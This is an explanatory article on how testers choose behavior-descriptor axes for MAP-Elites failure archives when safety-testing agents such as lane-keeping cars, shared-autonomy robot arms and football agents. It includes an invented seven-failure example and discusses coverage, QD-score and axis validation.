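# Behavior Descriptors: How Testers Decide Which Agent Failures Count as Distinct

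## What a failure archive is and what its axes decide

A behavior descriptor is a short list of numbers or labels that a testing program computes for every test it runs on an agent. An agent here is any system that observes its surroundings and acts on them step by step, such as software that drives a car, the controller of a walking robot, or a language model that operates a computer. For a driving program, the descriptor might be the radius of the road's tightest bend and the number of turns. The testing program sorts tests into cells by descriptor and keeps one test per cell. The descriptor therefore determines which failures the tester sees as separate findings and which ones the program discards because a worse failure landed in the same cell.

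Much automated safety testing has a narrower aim. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) sort the field's work into three tasks: finding one disturbance that makes a system fail, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A tester can finish any of these without learning how many different ways the system can fail. Quality-diversity search, a family of methods that keep the best example found of each kind instead of one best example overall, is suited to finding those different ways. In *From Admission to Retention*, Calamita, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) describe failure discovery in these terms, as a search for distinct ways to fail. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) give a practical argument for this approach.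 An engineer learns little more from many similar car crashes than from one, while varied failures help to improve the agent and give some idea of how much of its behavior the tests have exercised.

Any two crashes differ in some way, even if only by a few centimeters of road, so a tester who wants distinct failures has to choose which kinds of difference count. Each kind becomes an axis of a map, and the archive is the map together with the tests kept in it.

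### What happens in one test

A test starts from a scenario, the settings that define the situation the agent will face, such as the shape of a road, the position of a ball, or the push a spacecraft receives at the start of its descent. A simulator, a program that imitates the relevant part of the world, loads these settings. The agent receives an observation and chooses an action, the simulator computes what happens next, and the cycle repeats until the run ends. The recorded sequence of states is the trajectory. Corso and colleagues write this process as s = f(x), where x is whatever the tester can vary and s is the trajectory. The function f includes both the agent and the simulator, and neither changes during testing.

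A failure test, which software engineers call an oracle, then checks the trajectory against a rule and returns pass or fail. In Mazouni and colleagues' experiments, a simulated spacecraft fails if it crashes or leaves the visible area, and a two-legged walking robot fails if its body touches the ground.

A pass/fail verdict alone gives a search almost no guidance, because most small changes to a passing scenario produce another pass. So testers add a severity, a score for how badly the run went that also separates near-failures from safe passes. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues, 2021) tested a simulated car whose neural network steers it along a lane from camera images. The severity score was half the lane's width minus the car's greatest distance from the middle of the lane during the drive. A car that reached the edge scored zero and one that left the lane scored below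 zero, so lower scores were more severe.

Other testers measure severity differently. Mazouni and colleagues used the total reward the agent collected during the run, counting a low total as severe. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, tested agents that play simulated football and used an estimate of regret, the gap between the agent's result and what a reference player achieves from the same starting position. A hopeless position has low regret even if the agent loses badly, because the reference player would have lost too.

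A run can count as severe because of its poor reward and still pass, so an archive that ranks tests by severity will hold such runs alongside real failures. Mazouni and colleagues store the verdict with each test and pick out the failures after the search.

### How MAP-Elites fills the archive

The standard quality-diversity algorithm is MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites). It builds on novelty search, an algorithm by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley that rewarded candidates only for behaving unlike earlier ones, and on their 2011 extension, in which candidates also competed on quality against their nearest neighbors. Mouret and Clune (2015) replaced the shifting neighborhoods with a fixed grid in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, and Cully and Demiris (2017) described both approaches as variants of one framework in *Quality and Diversity Optimization*.

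Mouret and Clune had design problems in mind, such as finding the fastest robot for every combination of height and weight. In testing, the agent stays fixed while the search varies the scenarios, and the best test in a cell is the one on which the agent did worst.

Before the search the tester supplies a severity score, a set of axes, and the cuts that divide each axis into intervals. The axes and cuts together make a grid of cells. The program then generates a batch of random scenarios, runs the agent on each, and places every test in the cell that matches its descriptor. When two tests land in the same cell, the more severe one stays. The test currently holding a cell is its elite. From there the program repeats five steps:

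1. It picks one of the occupied cells at random, each with the same chance, and takes the elite there as a parent.
2. It copies the parent's scenario and changes the copy slightly. In *DeepHyperion* a road is a smooth curve through a series of control points, so a mutation moves the points a little. If the new road crosses itself or leaves the permitted square, the program tries again.
3. It runs the agent on the new scenario and records the trajectory.
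4. It computes the descriptor and the severity of the run.
5. It looks up the cell that the descriptor points to. If the cell is empty, the new test takes it. If an elite is already there, the program compares the two severities, keeps the worse failure and discards the other test.

The loop stops when the budget runs out. Mazouni and colleagues allowed 5,000 tests per search. Zohdinasab and colleagues allowed ten hours, since a single simulated drive takes minutes.

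With some axes, testers can write down one scenario for each cell without a search. Other axes depend on what happens during the test. Nobody can look at a road and tell that the car will leave it at 8 meters per second, so the program has to try roads and see which cell each one falls in.

Step 1 draws the parents of new tests from the archive, so a test that loses its cell can't produce new ones. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of elites in an experiment on small neural networks and found that most descended from parents nearby on the map. None of the elites they sampled had a parent more than halfway across it. The axes therefore affect which tests the search generates as well as which it keeps, and a bad choice of axes can leave a whole region of the search with few new tests.

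### Coverage and QD-score

Coverage, one of the two numbers usually reported with an archive, is the share of cells that hold at least one test. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) computes it over the whole grid, which is the simpler method. Mouret and Clune divide by the number of cells that can be filled, because some combinations cannot occur. For example, physics may rule out a robot of a certain height and weight. Their denominator is fairer, but testers seldom know it. An empty cell may mean that no scenario leads there or that the search has not found one yet, and the archive looks the same in both cases.

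A failure archive is best judged by the number of cells that hold a failure, because an occupied cell may hold only a near miss. With the most productive pair of axes in *DeepHyperion*, the search occupied an average of 111.8 of 625 possible cells, of which 53.4 held a failure and the rest held near misses. Mazouni and colleagues also report the number of cells with a failure separately from the number of occupied cells.

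Coverage ignores how good the elites are, and the QD-score makes up for that. Pugh and colleagues (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, define it as the sum

QD-score = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₜ

where t is the number of cells and Qᵢ is the highest score found in cell i, or 0 if the cell is empty. Their own experiments show why they wanted it. They searched for ways in which a simulated robot could drive through a maze, on a map of 1,024 cells, with a top score of 1,000 per cell. Most of the 20 MAP-Elites runs on their smallest maze reached between 950,000 and 1,000,000 points. Three runs ended at 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000, although each had filled every cell. In many of those cells the robot was simply driving around inside the same dead end.

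Summing scores into a QD-score works only if every score is zero or higher. Filling a new cell with a negative score would lower the total, so testers shift the scale first. QD-scores from maps with different axes aren't comparable, because each one describes how well a search filled one particular grid, and a tester can raise it by choosing a grid that is easier to fill.

### Axes and severity do different jobs

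The axes determine which tests compete for the same cell, and severity determines which of them is kept. In Samvelyan's football map, the axes include the position of the ball, with the pitch divided into 160 areas, and regret determines which starting position represents each area. Replacing regret with goals conceded would change the starting position kept for many areas, while replacing ball position with the number of defenders would change what counts as a separate weakness.

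*DeepHyperion* shows how much the choice of axes matters. Zohdinasab and colleagues kept the car, the severity and the ten hours per search the same, and varied only the axes. They used five pairs drawn from measures such as turn count, tightest radius, mean distance from the lane center and variation in the steering angle. Every pair yielded at least 10.5 failure cells on average, and the best pair, mean distance from the center with steering variation, yielded 53.4. That pair produced fewer failing roads per search than mean distance with turn count (183 against 213), but spread them over more cells.

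Part of the difference between 53.4 and 10.5 reflects what each search came across, because each pair of axes also guided its own search. A count of cells also doesn't show how many separate faults in the neural network caused the failures in them. The fivefold difference therefore doesn't mean five times as many faults in the car. Seeing how far the number of cells can differ from the number of causes requires a case where the causes are known.

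### An invented example: seven failures on two maps

In this invented example, a program keeps a car in its lane by controlling steering and speed, and a search has found seven scenarios in which the car leaves the road. An engineer then traced the seven failures to four causes. In cause A, the car does not slow down for a sharp bend. In cause B, the steering overcorrects and the car weaves off the road. In cause C, a software limit on the steering angle keeps the car from turning tightly enough, even at low speed. In cause D, the camera software mistakes a repaired strip of asphalt for the lane line, and the car follows it off the road.

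| Failure | Tightest turn radius (m) | Number of turns | Speed on leaving the road (m/s) | Steering variation (degrees) | Severity: distance off the road (m) | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 12 | 2 | 14 | 5 | 2.1 | A |
| F2 | 13 | 6 | 14 | 6 | 1.7 | A |
| F3 | 38 | 2 | 9 | 24 | 1.2 | B |
| F4 | 37 | 3 | 8 | 22 | 1.5 | B |
| F5 | 14 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 0.9 | C |
| F6 | 36 | 6 | 9 | 21 | 1.0 | B |
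| F7 | 40 | 2 | 14 | 6 | 0.8 | D |

Map 1 describes the road by its tightest radius, split at 25 meters, and its number of turns, split between four and five. Both are input axes, which a program can compute before the car moves.

| Map 1 | Failures that land in the cell | Elite | Cause of the elite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight bend, 4 turns or fewer | F1, F5 | F1 | A |
| Tight bend, 5 turns or more | F2 | F2 | A |
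| Wide bends only, 4 turns or fewer | F3, F4, F7 | F4 | B |
| Wide bends only, 5 turns or more | F6 | F6 | B |

Map 2 describes the drive on two axes: speed on leaving the road, split at 10 meters per second, and steering variation, split at 15 degrees. These are outcome axes, which can be measured only after the agent has run.

| Map 2 | Failures that land in the cell | Elite | Cause of the elite |
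|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, steady steering | F1, F2, F7 | F1 | A |
| Fast, unsteady steering | none | none | none |
| Slow, steady steering | F5 | F5 | C |
| Slow, unsteady steering | F3, F4, F6 | F4 | B |

Map 2 contains elites from three causes and Map 1 from only two, although Map 1 scores higher on both of the usual measures. Map 1 fills all four cells and has a QD-score of 2.1 + 1.7 + 1.5 + 1.0 = 6.3, while Map 2 fills three cells and has a QD-score of 2.1 + 0.9 + 1.5 = 4.5. An engineer who worked through Map 1 would fix the late braking and the weaving, find no failures on rerunning those four tests, and ship a car that still cannot get round a sharp bend. Neither map contains a failure from cause D.

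Changing the severity measure can change which failures Map 1 keeps, but not which cell each test falls in. Suppose the tester ranks failures by the speed at which the car leaves the road. F7, at 14 meters per second, ranks above F3 and F4, so the map keeps F1, F2, F6 and F7. Cause D now appears in the map, cause C is still missing, and coverage remains four out of four.

Cutting radius at 25 and speed at 10 gives every cause exactly one elite, again with distance off the road as the severity. F1 and F2 share one cell, F5 and F7 each have their own, and F3, F4 and F6 share the last. This map's QD-score is 5.3, which is lower than Map 1's, even though Map 1 has half as many causes. The tester could not have known beforehand to use this pair of axes, because a real search begins without the table's column of causes.

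### Merged, split and hidden failures

The example contains three separate things that can go wrong, and they call for different remedies.

Merged failures have different causes but fall into the same cell, so the archive keeps only one of them. On Map 1, F1 and F5 merge because both roads have a tight bend and two turns, and the map does not record that one car was going too fast and the other could not turn its wheels far enough. F7 merges with F3 and F4. On Map 2, the only merger is F7 with F1 and F2. Three failures also share the cell for slow and unsteady driving, but they all come from cause B, so the archive is meant to drop two of them.

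A split failure is one cause spread over several cells and counted several times. Map 1 splits cause A between F1 and F2 because one road had two turns and the other had six, and it splits cause B the same way. The number of turns has nothing to do with why the car failed, so this axis doubles the count without adding information. Finer cells would increase the count further.

Mazouni and colleagues may have met such a split in practice. Their axes for the simulated spacecraft were its horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground. On that map, MAP-Elites found 189% more failure cells than random testing. But when they compared the states in which the failing runs ended, the failures from the quality-diversity searches were up to 30% closer together than those from random testing. They suggest that the spacecraft touched down in many different places and then struck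 the same edge of the terrain. If so, much of the gain in distinct failures came from the same crash reached in different ways, though they did not trace the causes one by one.

A failure is hidden when the archive keeps neither its test nor another test with the same cause. F5 and F7 are hidden on Map 1, and F7 is hidden on Map 2. F3 is not hidden, even though both maps discard it, because F4 has the same cause. Merging can hide a failure, but it does not always do so. When speed replaced distance as the severity on Map 1, F7 took a cell from cause B, but cause B stayed in the archive because F6, another of its failures, occupied the neighboring cell. Splitting a cause across cells is wasteful, but it gives the cause a second chance of staying in the archive.

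A tester who saved every run, including the ones that lost their cell, could still find F7 in the log, because the simulator ran it and the oracle flagged it. A failure can also stay hidden because the search never produced it. If the mutations change only the shape of the road, no test will put the car in fog, and neither the archive nor the log will hold a failure that requires fog.

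## Describing the scenario or describing what the agent did

Map 1 and Map 2 sorted the same seven crashes differently because Map 1 described the road, while Map 2 described what the agent did on it. A tester has to choose between these two kinds of description before picking a particular measure.

A tester can compute a road's value on an input axis without running a simulation, so they can sort a thousand roads by their tightest bend and skip those whose cells already have enough tests. They can also set the value directly, for example by drawing a road with a 12-meter bend. Because the value does not depend on the agent, a road falls in the same cell whichever car drives along it.

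With an outcome axis, the program must finish a full run before it can place a test in a cell, and the tester cannot choose a test's cell directly. The cell also depends on the agent. After an update to the steering software, the same road may lead to a crash at another speed, or to no crash, which moves the test to a different cell.

Mazouni and colleagues accepted these drawbacks because they wanted to find different ways for the agent to fail, and a setting such as the strength of gravity has no behavior of its own. They could borrow their axes from robotics, where researchers had long used quality-diversity search to find varied controllers for one fixed task. The same axes describe how a tested agent handled each scenario.

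### What each kind of axis merges

Input axes merge failures that start from similar scenarios, even when they go wrong for different reasons. In Map 1, this merged the late braking with the limited steering angle. Outcome axes instead merge failures that look alike but have different triggers, such as the late braking and the misread strip of asphalt in Map 2.

If another car pulls in a meter ahead on a highway and brakes, no driver could avoid hitting it. If it brakes from a safe distance and the driving program still hits it, the program is at fault. An axis for the type of collision records both as rear-end collisions and puts them in the same cell. *Dynasto* separates them with rules that check what happened before the crash. Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) tested two driving programs on a simulated two-lane highway with one other car, which they had trained to provoke crashes.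 Their rules discard a crash if the other car left less than a safe distance when it changed lanes or braked, or if it ran into the tested car from behind.

### The robot arm that guesses what a person wants

The effect of input axes is easiest to see in an experiment that applied quality-diversity search to robots that work with people. In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) tested a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick toward one of several bottles on a table. The arm does not know which bottle the person wants, so it estimates a probability for each one from the joystick movements and adds its own motion toward the likely ones. Roboticists call this shared autonomy, and the experiment tested a widely used algorithm for it, hindsight optimization.

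Each scenario specified where two or three bottles stood, within an area of 25 by 20 centimeters, and how a simulated person would steer. The person's planned path was a straight line to the chosen bottle with five waypoints, and the search could shift each waypoint sideways by up to 5 centimeters. The simulated person pushed the joystick toward the next waypoint, and pushed harder the farther away it was. A run ended when the arm reached the chosen bottle or after 10 seconds, and the severity was the time taken.

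Fontaine and Nikolaidis built their maps from three axes:

- Goal distance is the distance from the person's bottle to the nearest other bottle, from 0 to 32 centimeters in 25 intervals. They expected the arm to guess better when the bottles stood farther apart.
- Human variation measures how far the person's path departs from the straight line. It is √(d₁² + … + d₅²), where dᵢ is the sideways shift of waypoint i, and it runs from 0 to 11 centimeters in 100 intervals.
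- Inferred rationality, written β, measures how directly the person's joystick commands head for the bottle. The underlying model assumes that a person chooses a command u with a probability proportional to e^(βQ(u)), where Q(u) is higher for commands that bring the arm closer to the goal at little effort. At β = 0 the commands are random, and at a very high β they point straight at the bottle. The program considered a set of values up to 1,000, updated the probability of each at the start and at every waypoint, and recorded the most probable value at the end.

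Goal distance and human variation are input axes. Inferred rationality is an outcome axis, even though it describes the person, because the person's commands depend on the arm's position and the arm moves partly on its own.

They compared MAP-Elites with random search, which draws every setting evenly from its permitted range, and with CMA-ES, an optimizer that moves a population of scenarios toward the most severe failures. They ran five searches of 10,000 scenarios each for every combination of map and method. The table gives average coverage.

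| Map | Random search | CMA-ES | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal distance and inferred rationality, two bottles | 22.3% | 24.8% | 62.8% |
| Goal distance and human variation, two bottles | 48.4% | 38.9% | 63.0% |
| Goal distance and human variation, three bottles | 41.9% | 34.5% | 57.4% |

With two bottles, replacing the human variation descriptor with inferred rationality cut random search's coverage by more than half but barely changed MAP-Elites' coverage. Some of the empty cells can never be filled, because the scale for goal distance starts at zero and two bottles cannot stand in the same place.

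### Why evenly drawn scenarios crowd into part of the map

Random search sampled its settings evenly, but its tests still clustered in one part of each map. Fontaine and Nikolaidis call this behavior space distortion. It happens because the descriptor combines several settings into one number, and some values of that number come from far more combinations than others.

Human variation shows how strong the effect is. Its value is near 0 only when all five waypoints lie close to the line, and near 11 centimeters only when all five lie close to their limits. Most random draws mix large and small shifts, so roughly two in three land between 5 and 7.6 centimeters. The chance of a value below 1 centimeter is about 1 in 19,000, which is the volume of a five-dimensional ball of radius 1 divided by the volume of a five-dimensional cube with sides of 10. A random search of 10,000 scenarios will often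 include no person who steers almost perfectly.

Inferred rationality values cluster toward the low end, because a single waypoint off the line already makes low values more probable. Elites also gathered in the cells at the cutoff of 1,000, because rationality has no natural upper limit. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) describes the same clustering for the average distance between objects in a room. If a program scatters many objects at random, that average hardly changes from scene to scene, and scenes with everything close together or far apart almost never occur.

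With an input axis, a tester can remove the distortion without a search. To spread tests evenly over human variation, the program picks a value first and then scales a random set of shifts until they produce it. This doesn't work for inferred rationality, because its value depends on how the arm reacts. MAP-Elites handles this by drawing parents from the map, so an elite in a sparse corner is as likely to be chosen as one in the crowded middle. Small changes to that elite tend to produce neighbors in the same corner.

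### Two bottles in a line

Fontaine and Nikolaidis had expected some of the failures on the maps. When the person steered erratically, the arm sometimes settled on the wrong bottle. But the maps also held timeouts at a human variation of almost 0, where the person steered nearly perfectly. When they replayed one of these runs, they found that one bottle stood close behind the other. The person wanted the far bottle, but the arm went to the near one and stayed there.

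They traced the behavior to two features of the simulation. First, the algorithm assigns a constant penalty when the arm is far from a bottle and a smaller one, shrinking as the arm gets closer, when it is near. As the arm passed the near bottle, the penalty for that bottle dropped, and the algorithm shifted probability onto it. Second, the simulated person pushed only gently when the arm was close to a waypoint, so the arm's own pull toward the near bottle cancelled the push. A real person could free the arm by pushing the joystick all the way, but would have to work against the robot.

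Goal distance alone can't identify this arrangement. A bottle 8 centimeters behind another has the same goal distance as a bottle 8 centimeters to its side, so with equally steady steering the two scenes fall in one cell, even though only the first puts the wrong bottle in the arm's path. Severity doesn't separate them either if both end in a timeout, because every timeout scores 10 seconds. MAP-Elites replaces an elite only with a strictly worse test, so the cell keeps whichever scene the search found first. Fontaine and Nikolaidis found the line-up failure by watching replays of elites.

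They proposed adding an axis that measures alignment. The angle of the line between the two bottles would be enough, and it is another input axis. More generally, they recommended that testers start with an initial set of axes, study the failures, and build new axes from what they notice.

The map can also mislead by separating failures that have the same cause. When Fontaine and Nikolaidis removed the falling part of the cost, the arm reached the right bottle both in the line-up and in the example with erratic steering. Those two failures are far apart on the axis of human variation, but one change to the algorithm fixed both.

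Football agents present the same difficulty on a larger map. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) sort tests by which of 160 areas the ball starts in and by the reference player whose result defines regret. The reference player is either one of 48 saved versions of the tested agent from its own training or one of three simple programmed opponents. That makes 160 × 51 = 8,160 cells, and both axes are known before kickoff. The scenario also fixes the positions of 20 players, but these don't affect the cell. The researchers identified the agent's weaknesses by watching the highest-ranking tests: it passed to offside players, shot into its own goal, and could not stop opponents who ran slowly. The map has no axis for any of these, so a test that reveals an own goal and one that reveals an offside pass compete for the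 same cell if they share a starting area and a reference player.

### Do varied scenarios produce varied failures?

If different scenarios reliably led to different failures, testers could vary the inputs and ignore the outcomes. INDAGO-Nexus, from *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025), provides a test of this idea because it searches for varied inputs but counts distinct failures by outcome. It builds on INDAGO, an earlier tool by Biagiola and Tonella, which trains a small neural network on records from the agent's own training to predict, without simulation, how likely a scenario is to end in failure. INDAGO then searches for the scenarios with the highest predicted probability of failure.

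INDAGO-Nexus adds a second goal to the search, the distance between a new scenario's settings and those of the scenarios it has already selected. It does not use a map or cells. Both goals take little computation because neither requires running the simulator. The search keeps the scenarios that no other scenario beats on both goals, and in the version that Bartlett and colleagues compared with INDAGO, it selects the one that best balances the two. After many rounds, the simulator runs the selected scenarios.

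The researchers used the outcomes only after this step. They reduced the recorded trajectory of each failed run to a few numbers, grouped similar trajectories with a standard clustering method, and counted each group as one distinct failure. They grouped the settings of the failing scenarios in the same way. For both groupings they computed entropy, which is 0 when all the failures fall in one group and rises as they spread more evenly over several.

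The table gives medians over 50 searches, with INDAGO-Nexus first and INDAGO second.

| Agent | Distinct failures | Entropy of failing scenarios | Entropy of failing trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking a car among parked cars | 7 against 5 | 63.95 against 0.00 | 61.98 against 49.37 |
| Driving a car around a track | 5.5 against 3 | 57.06 against 61.72 | 71.90 against 34.36 |
| Walking humanoid robot | 1 against 1 | 0.00 against 28.90 | 0.00 against 0.00 |

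In the parking task, variety among inputs went together with variety among outcomes. INDAGO-Nexus found fewer failures than INDAGO, 10 against 14.5, but they were of more kinds. In a typical INDAGO search, all the failing scenarios fell into one group, yet they produced five kinds of failing trajectory. Map axes based on the scenario settings could easily have merged several of those kinds.

The driving results are harder to explain. INDAGO-Nexus's failing trajectories had roughly twice the entropy of INDAGO's, but its failing scenarios were no more varied. Another version of INDAGO-Nexus, which always selected the scenario with the highest predicted chance of failure, raised scenario entropy to 74.70, but its trajectory entropy was lower, at 64.99. So in this task, more varied scenarios did not lead to more varied trajectories. The results also varied widely between searches, with a median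 of 5.5 distinct failures per search and an interquartile range of six.

For the humanoid, both tools typically found at most one or two failures, too few to judge variety. INDAGO-Nexus reached its first failure sooner than INDAGO with all three agents, by 18% in parking, 36% with the humanoid and 67% in driving. Variety among the settings is a useful guide for a search limited to a few runs, but a tester who wants to know how many kinds of failure the search found has to look at what the agent did in those runs.

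### Mixed maps

A map can have one axis of each kind. *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023) uses such a map for a robot arm that works beside a person. The person sticks labels on packages while the robot stamps them, and the robot tries to guess which package the person is reaching for so that it can go to another. The input axis is the smallest distance between packages, and the outcome axis is the highest probability the robot gave to a wrong guess during the run.

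The outcome axis separates two failures in which the robot took too long. In one, the robot guessed wrong, moved toward the package that the person also wanted, and had to go all the way back. In the other, it never gave a wrong guess a probability above 0.3, but the layout of the packages led its arm close to a collision with itself or to the limits of its joints, so it had to stop and plan a new route. An axis for the length of the robot's path would tend to merge these failures because both involved a long detour. An engineer would fix the first in the part that guesses and the second in the part that plans movements.

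Bhatt and colleagues made a second map of the same task using only outcomes, the robot's path length and the time the person and robot spent waiting for each other. MAP-Elites did about as well on this map as their own more elaborate search, though it had done clearly worse on the mixed map. They attribute this to path length, which changes easily when the packages move a little. An outcome axis can therefore be easy to cover, and a short trial run will show whether it is.

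Another way to combine the two kinds is to search over inputs and sort the results by outcome afterward. Humeniuk and colleagues did this with their highway crashes. A first search trained the other car to provoke crashes, and a second replayed its maneuvers from different starting positions, lanes and speeds. They then turned each crash into a sequence of events, such as a lane change followed by braking, and grouped crashes with similar sequences. This reduced about 200 different failures for each driving program to about 12 patterns. Unlike a map, sorting afterward can't direct the search toward kinds of failure that are still missing, but the tester can change the grouping without rerunning anything.

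Every added axis multiplies the number of cells, so some testers give up the full grid. *WM-Cov* (2026), a scheme for judging sets of driving tests, has six categorical axes: the operating conditions, the interaction with other road users, the source of risk, the behavior of the agents, the type of failure, and whether the run is valid as evidence. The measure of coverage is

Cov = α × Σ w_d Cov_d + (1 − α) × Cov_pair

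Cov_d is the share of categories on axis d that the tests reach, and w_d is the weight of that axis. Cov_pair is the share of combinations reached on selected pairs of axes, such as behavior with failure type. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between single-axis and pair coverage. The formula includes pairs because driving failures often come from a situation and a behavior together. If six axes had five categories each, the full grid would have 15,625 cells, but all fifteen pairs would have only 375 combinations. However, a set of tests can cover every pair and still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once.

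### Choosing by purpose

Input axes are the better choice for marking off the conditions in which an agent is safe, because the people who run the agent can only act on what they know in advance. They can control how far apart the bottles are, but not whether the robot guesses correctly. In a map of the joystick task, Nikolaidis found that no run timed out when the objects were more than a certain distance apart, however erratically the person steered. Such a limit is only as reliable as the search behind it. In the same task, with 10,000 runs per search, Bhatt and colleagues found failures where the objects stood far apart and the person steered almost perfectly, a region in which MAP-Elites had found none. A limit on distance also does not account for conditions missing from the map, such as whether the objects stand in a line.

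Comparisons between two agents also call for input axes, because each scenario then stays in the same cell when the agent changes. But each agent's archive comes from its own search, and one search may have gone better than the other. To correct for this, testers can rerun the tests from both archives on both agents and compare the results cell by cell. An outcome axis is useful here if it records something that only one of the agents does. Fontaine and Nikolaidis compared hindsight optimization with linear policy blending, which mixes the person's command with the robot's own, and added an axis that recorded whether the arm hit an obstacle. Policy blending caused collisions even when the person steered almost perfectly. If the person steered around one side of the obstacle and the robot around the other, blending the two safe paths sent the arm into it. Hindsight optimization avoided collisions.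 On a map with this axis, an agent that never collides can fill at most half of the cells, so the safer agent may well have lower coverage.

Testers looking for causes to repair should start with outcome axes that are close to the parts of the agent an engineer can change. The probability of a wrong guess is a good example, though a tester can record it only if the agent exposes its estimates. The next step is to look for different triggers within each outcome cell, by adding an input axis or by replaying several of the runs that landed there, including those that were later displaced. The tests are worth keeping after the repair. If they are filed by input, they stay in the same cells for the new version, and the tester can see which still fail.

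## Choosing axes by hand and testing them

Fontaine and Nikolaidis learned only from replays that their axes for the robot arm left out the alignment of the bottles. Zohdinasab and colleagues wanted a more systematic method for DeepHyperion, so they had several people look at sample tests and name the differences they noticed. They then used a calculation to check whether a proposed formula measured those differences.

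They went through it twice, once for the roads that test the lane-keeping car and once for images of handwritten digits, which test a digit-reading neural network. That network is not an agent, but it provided the clearest example of an axis that failed the check.

### From sample tests to formulas

The procedure has five steps:

1. The testers draw a small pilot sample and assign each test to two people. For the digits, three people shared 30 images. For the roads, four people shared 40.
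2. Each person works alone, names any feature that seems to matter, and rates the test on it. For the boldness of a digit, the scale ran from −2 (very thin strokes) to 2 (very thick). A web page lists the names already in use, so that two people don't invent different words for the same thing.
3. The raters meet. They ignore differences of one step on the scale and discuss larger ones until they agree or the others decide. They can also add a feature that everyone overlooked, which is how the rotation of a digit became a candidate axis.
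4. Each person rates a larger batch alone, with one rater per test. This added 600 digits and 400 roads.
5. The testers write several formulas for each feature and compute them for every rated test. They keep the formula that correlates best with the ratings, provided the correlation is statistically significant.

The measure in the last step is Pearson's correlation coefficient,

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

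where xᵢ is the human rating of test i, yᵢ is the formula's value for it, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. It is 1 or −1 when the points lie on a straight line and near 0 when they follow no line at all. Agreement, in the table below, is the share of pilot tests on which the two raters differed by at most one step.

| Tests | Feature | Formula | Agreement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Discontinuity | Total distance between consecutive strokes | 100% | 0.90 |
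| Digits | Boldness | Number of light pixels | 100% | 0.67 |
| Digits | Rotation | Slope of a line fitted to the digit's pixels | not measured | 0.43 |
| Digits | Smoothness | Average angle of the curves | 66% | 0.05 |
| Roads | Orientation | Number of 10-degree compass sectors the road covers | 89.5% | 0.66 |
| Roads | Complexity | Number of turns sharper than 5 degrees | 87.5% | 0.63 |
| Roads | Smoothness | Radius of the tightest bend | 95.8% | 0.58 |

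Choosing and testing axes by hand is practical when people can judge the tests at a glance. Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues (2021) report in their follow-up study, *Efficient and Effective Feature Space Exploration for Testing Deep Learning Systems*, that rating took up to a minute per image. At that rate, rating the digits took at most 11 hours in total, split among three people, and rating the roads took at most 8 hours, split among four. These totals exclude meetings and time spent on formulas.

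### What the ratings can and cannot establish

Zohdinasab and colleagues dropped the smoothness of digits, so a misreading caused by a sharp corner has no axis of its own on their maps. Their raters agreed on smoothness to within one step on a five-level scale 66% of the time, but two people choosing at random would do so 52% of the time. On 30 images, that is about 20 agreements, compared with about 16 expected by chance. When raters disagree this much, no formula can match their ratings closely, so the correlation of 0.05 doesn't show whether the formula was poor or the idea of a smooth digit was too vague. A tester in this position could replace smoothness with a feature people judge more consistently, such as the number of corners, and rate the sample again.

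With 630 rated images, any correlation above about 0.08 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so significance is easy to reach. The size of the correlation is more informative. Its square gives the share of the variation in the ratings that the formula accounts for, which is 81% for discontinuity, 45% for boldness, 34% for the tightest bend and only 18% for rotation. Many digits will therefore sit in cells on the rotation axis that don't match how tilted they look.

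The researchers who designed the test generator also served as the raters, and they chose the best formula on the same images they used to calculate the reported correlation. With several hundred images, this reuse inflates the figures only slightly. Using the designers as raters is a more serious problem, because people who know how a tool makes its tests may notice only the differences it can produce. Raters who operate the agent or investigate its accidents would probably name other features.

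Two of the car's axes, steering variation and lane position (the car's mean distance from the middle of its lane), came from an earlier study of driving quality instead of the procedure, and nobody rated any drives to check them. The raters had seen the roads from above, with an outline of a car for scale, so they could only name features of roads. Testers who want outcome axes should show raters what the system did, such as the path the car took, which the procedure allows.

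### Five pairs of axes on one car

Zohdinasab and colleagues tried five pairs of axes on the car and ran ten searches with each. Lane position with steering variation filled the most cells with failures, averaging 53.4 against 10.5 for the worst pair, but it ranked second in the average number of failing roads.

| Pair of axes | Failing roads per search | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Turn count, steering variation | 139.8 | 64.0 |
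| Turn count, tightest radius | 142.9 | 59.5 |
| Lane position, tightest radius | 161.3 | 43.5 |
| Lane position, steering variation | 183.0 | 87.1 |
| Lane position, turn count | 213.0 | 87.6 |

The totals vary so much from search to search that only the gap between the last row and the first two exceeds the noise, and only slightly. The differences in cells are far larger, but the grid accounts for part of them. On the maps in the follow-up study, turn count ran only from 0 to 8, so failures could occupy at most nine rows of the grid, while a continuous measure such as steering variation had 25.

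A 25-by-25 grid also separates almost any two failures, whatever caused them. For comparison, Zohdinasab and colleagues ran DeepJanus, an earlier tool that looks for pairs of similar roads on which the car behaves differently. It found 5.2 failing roads per run, which occupied 5.1 cells on the map of lane position and steering variation.

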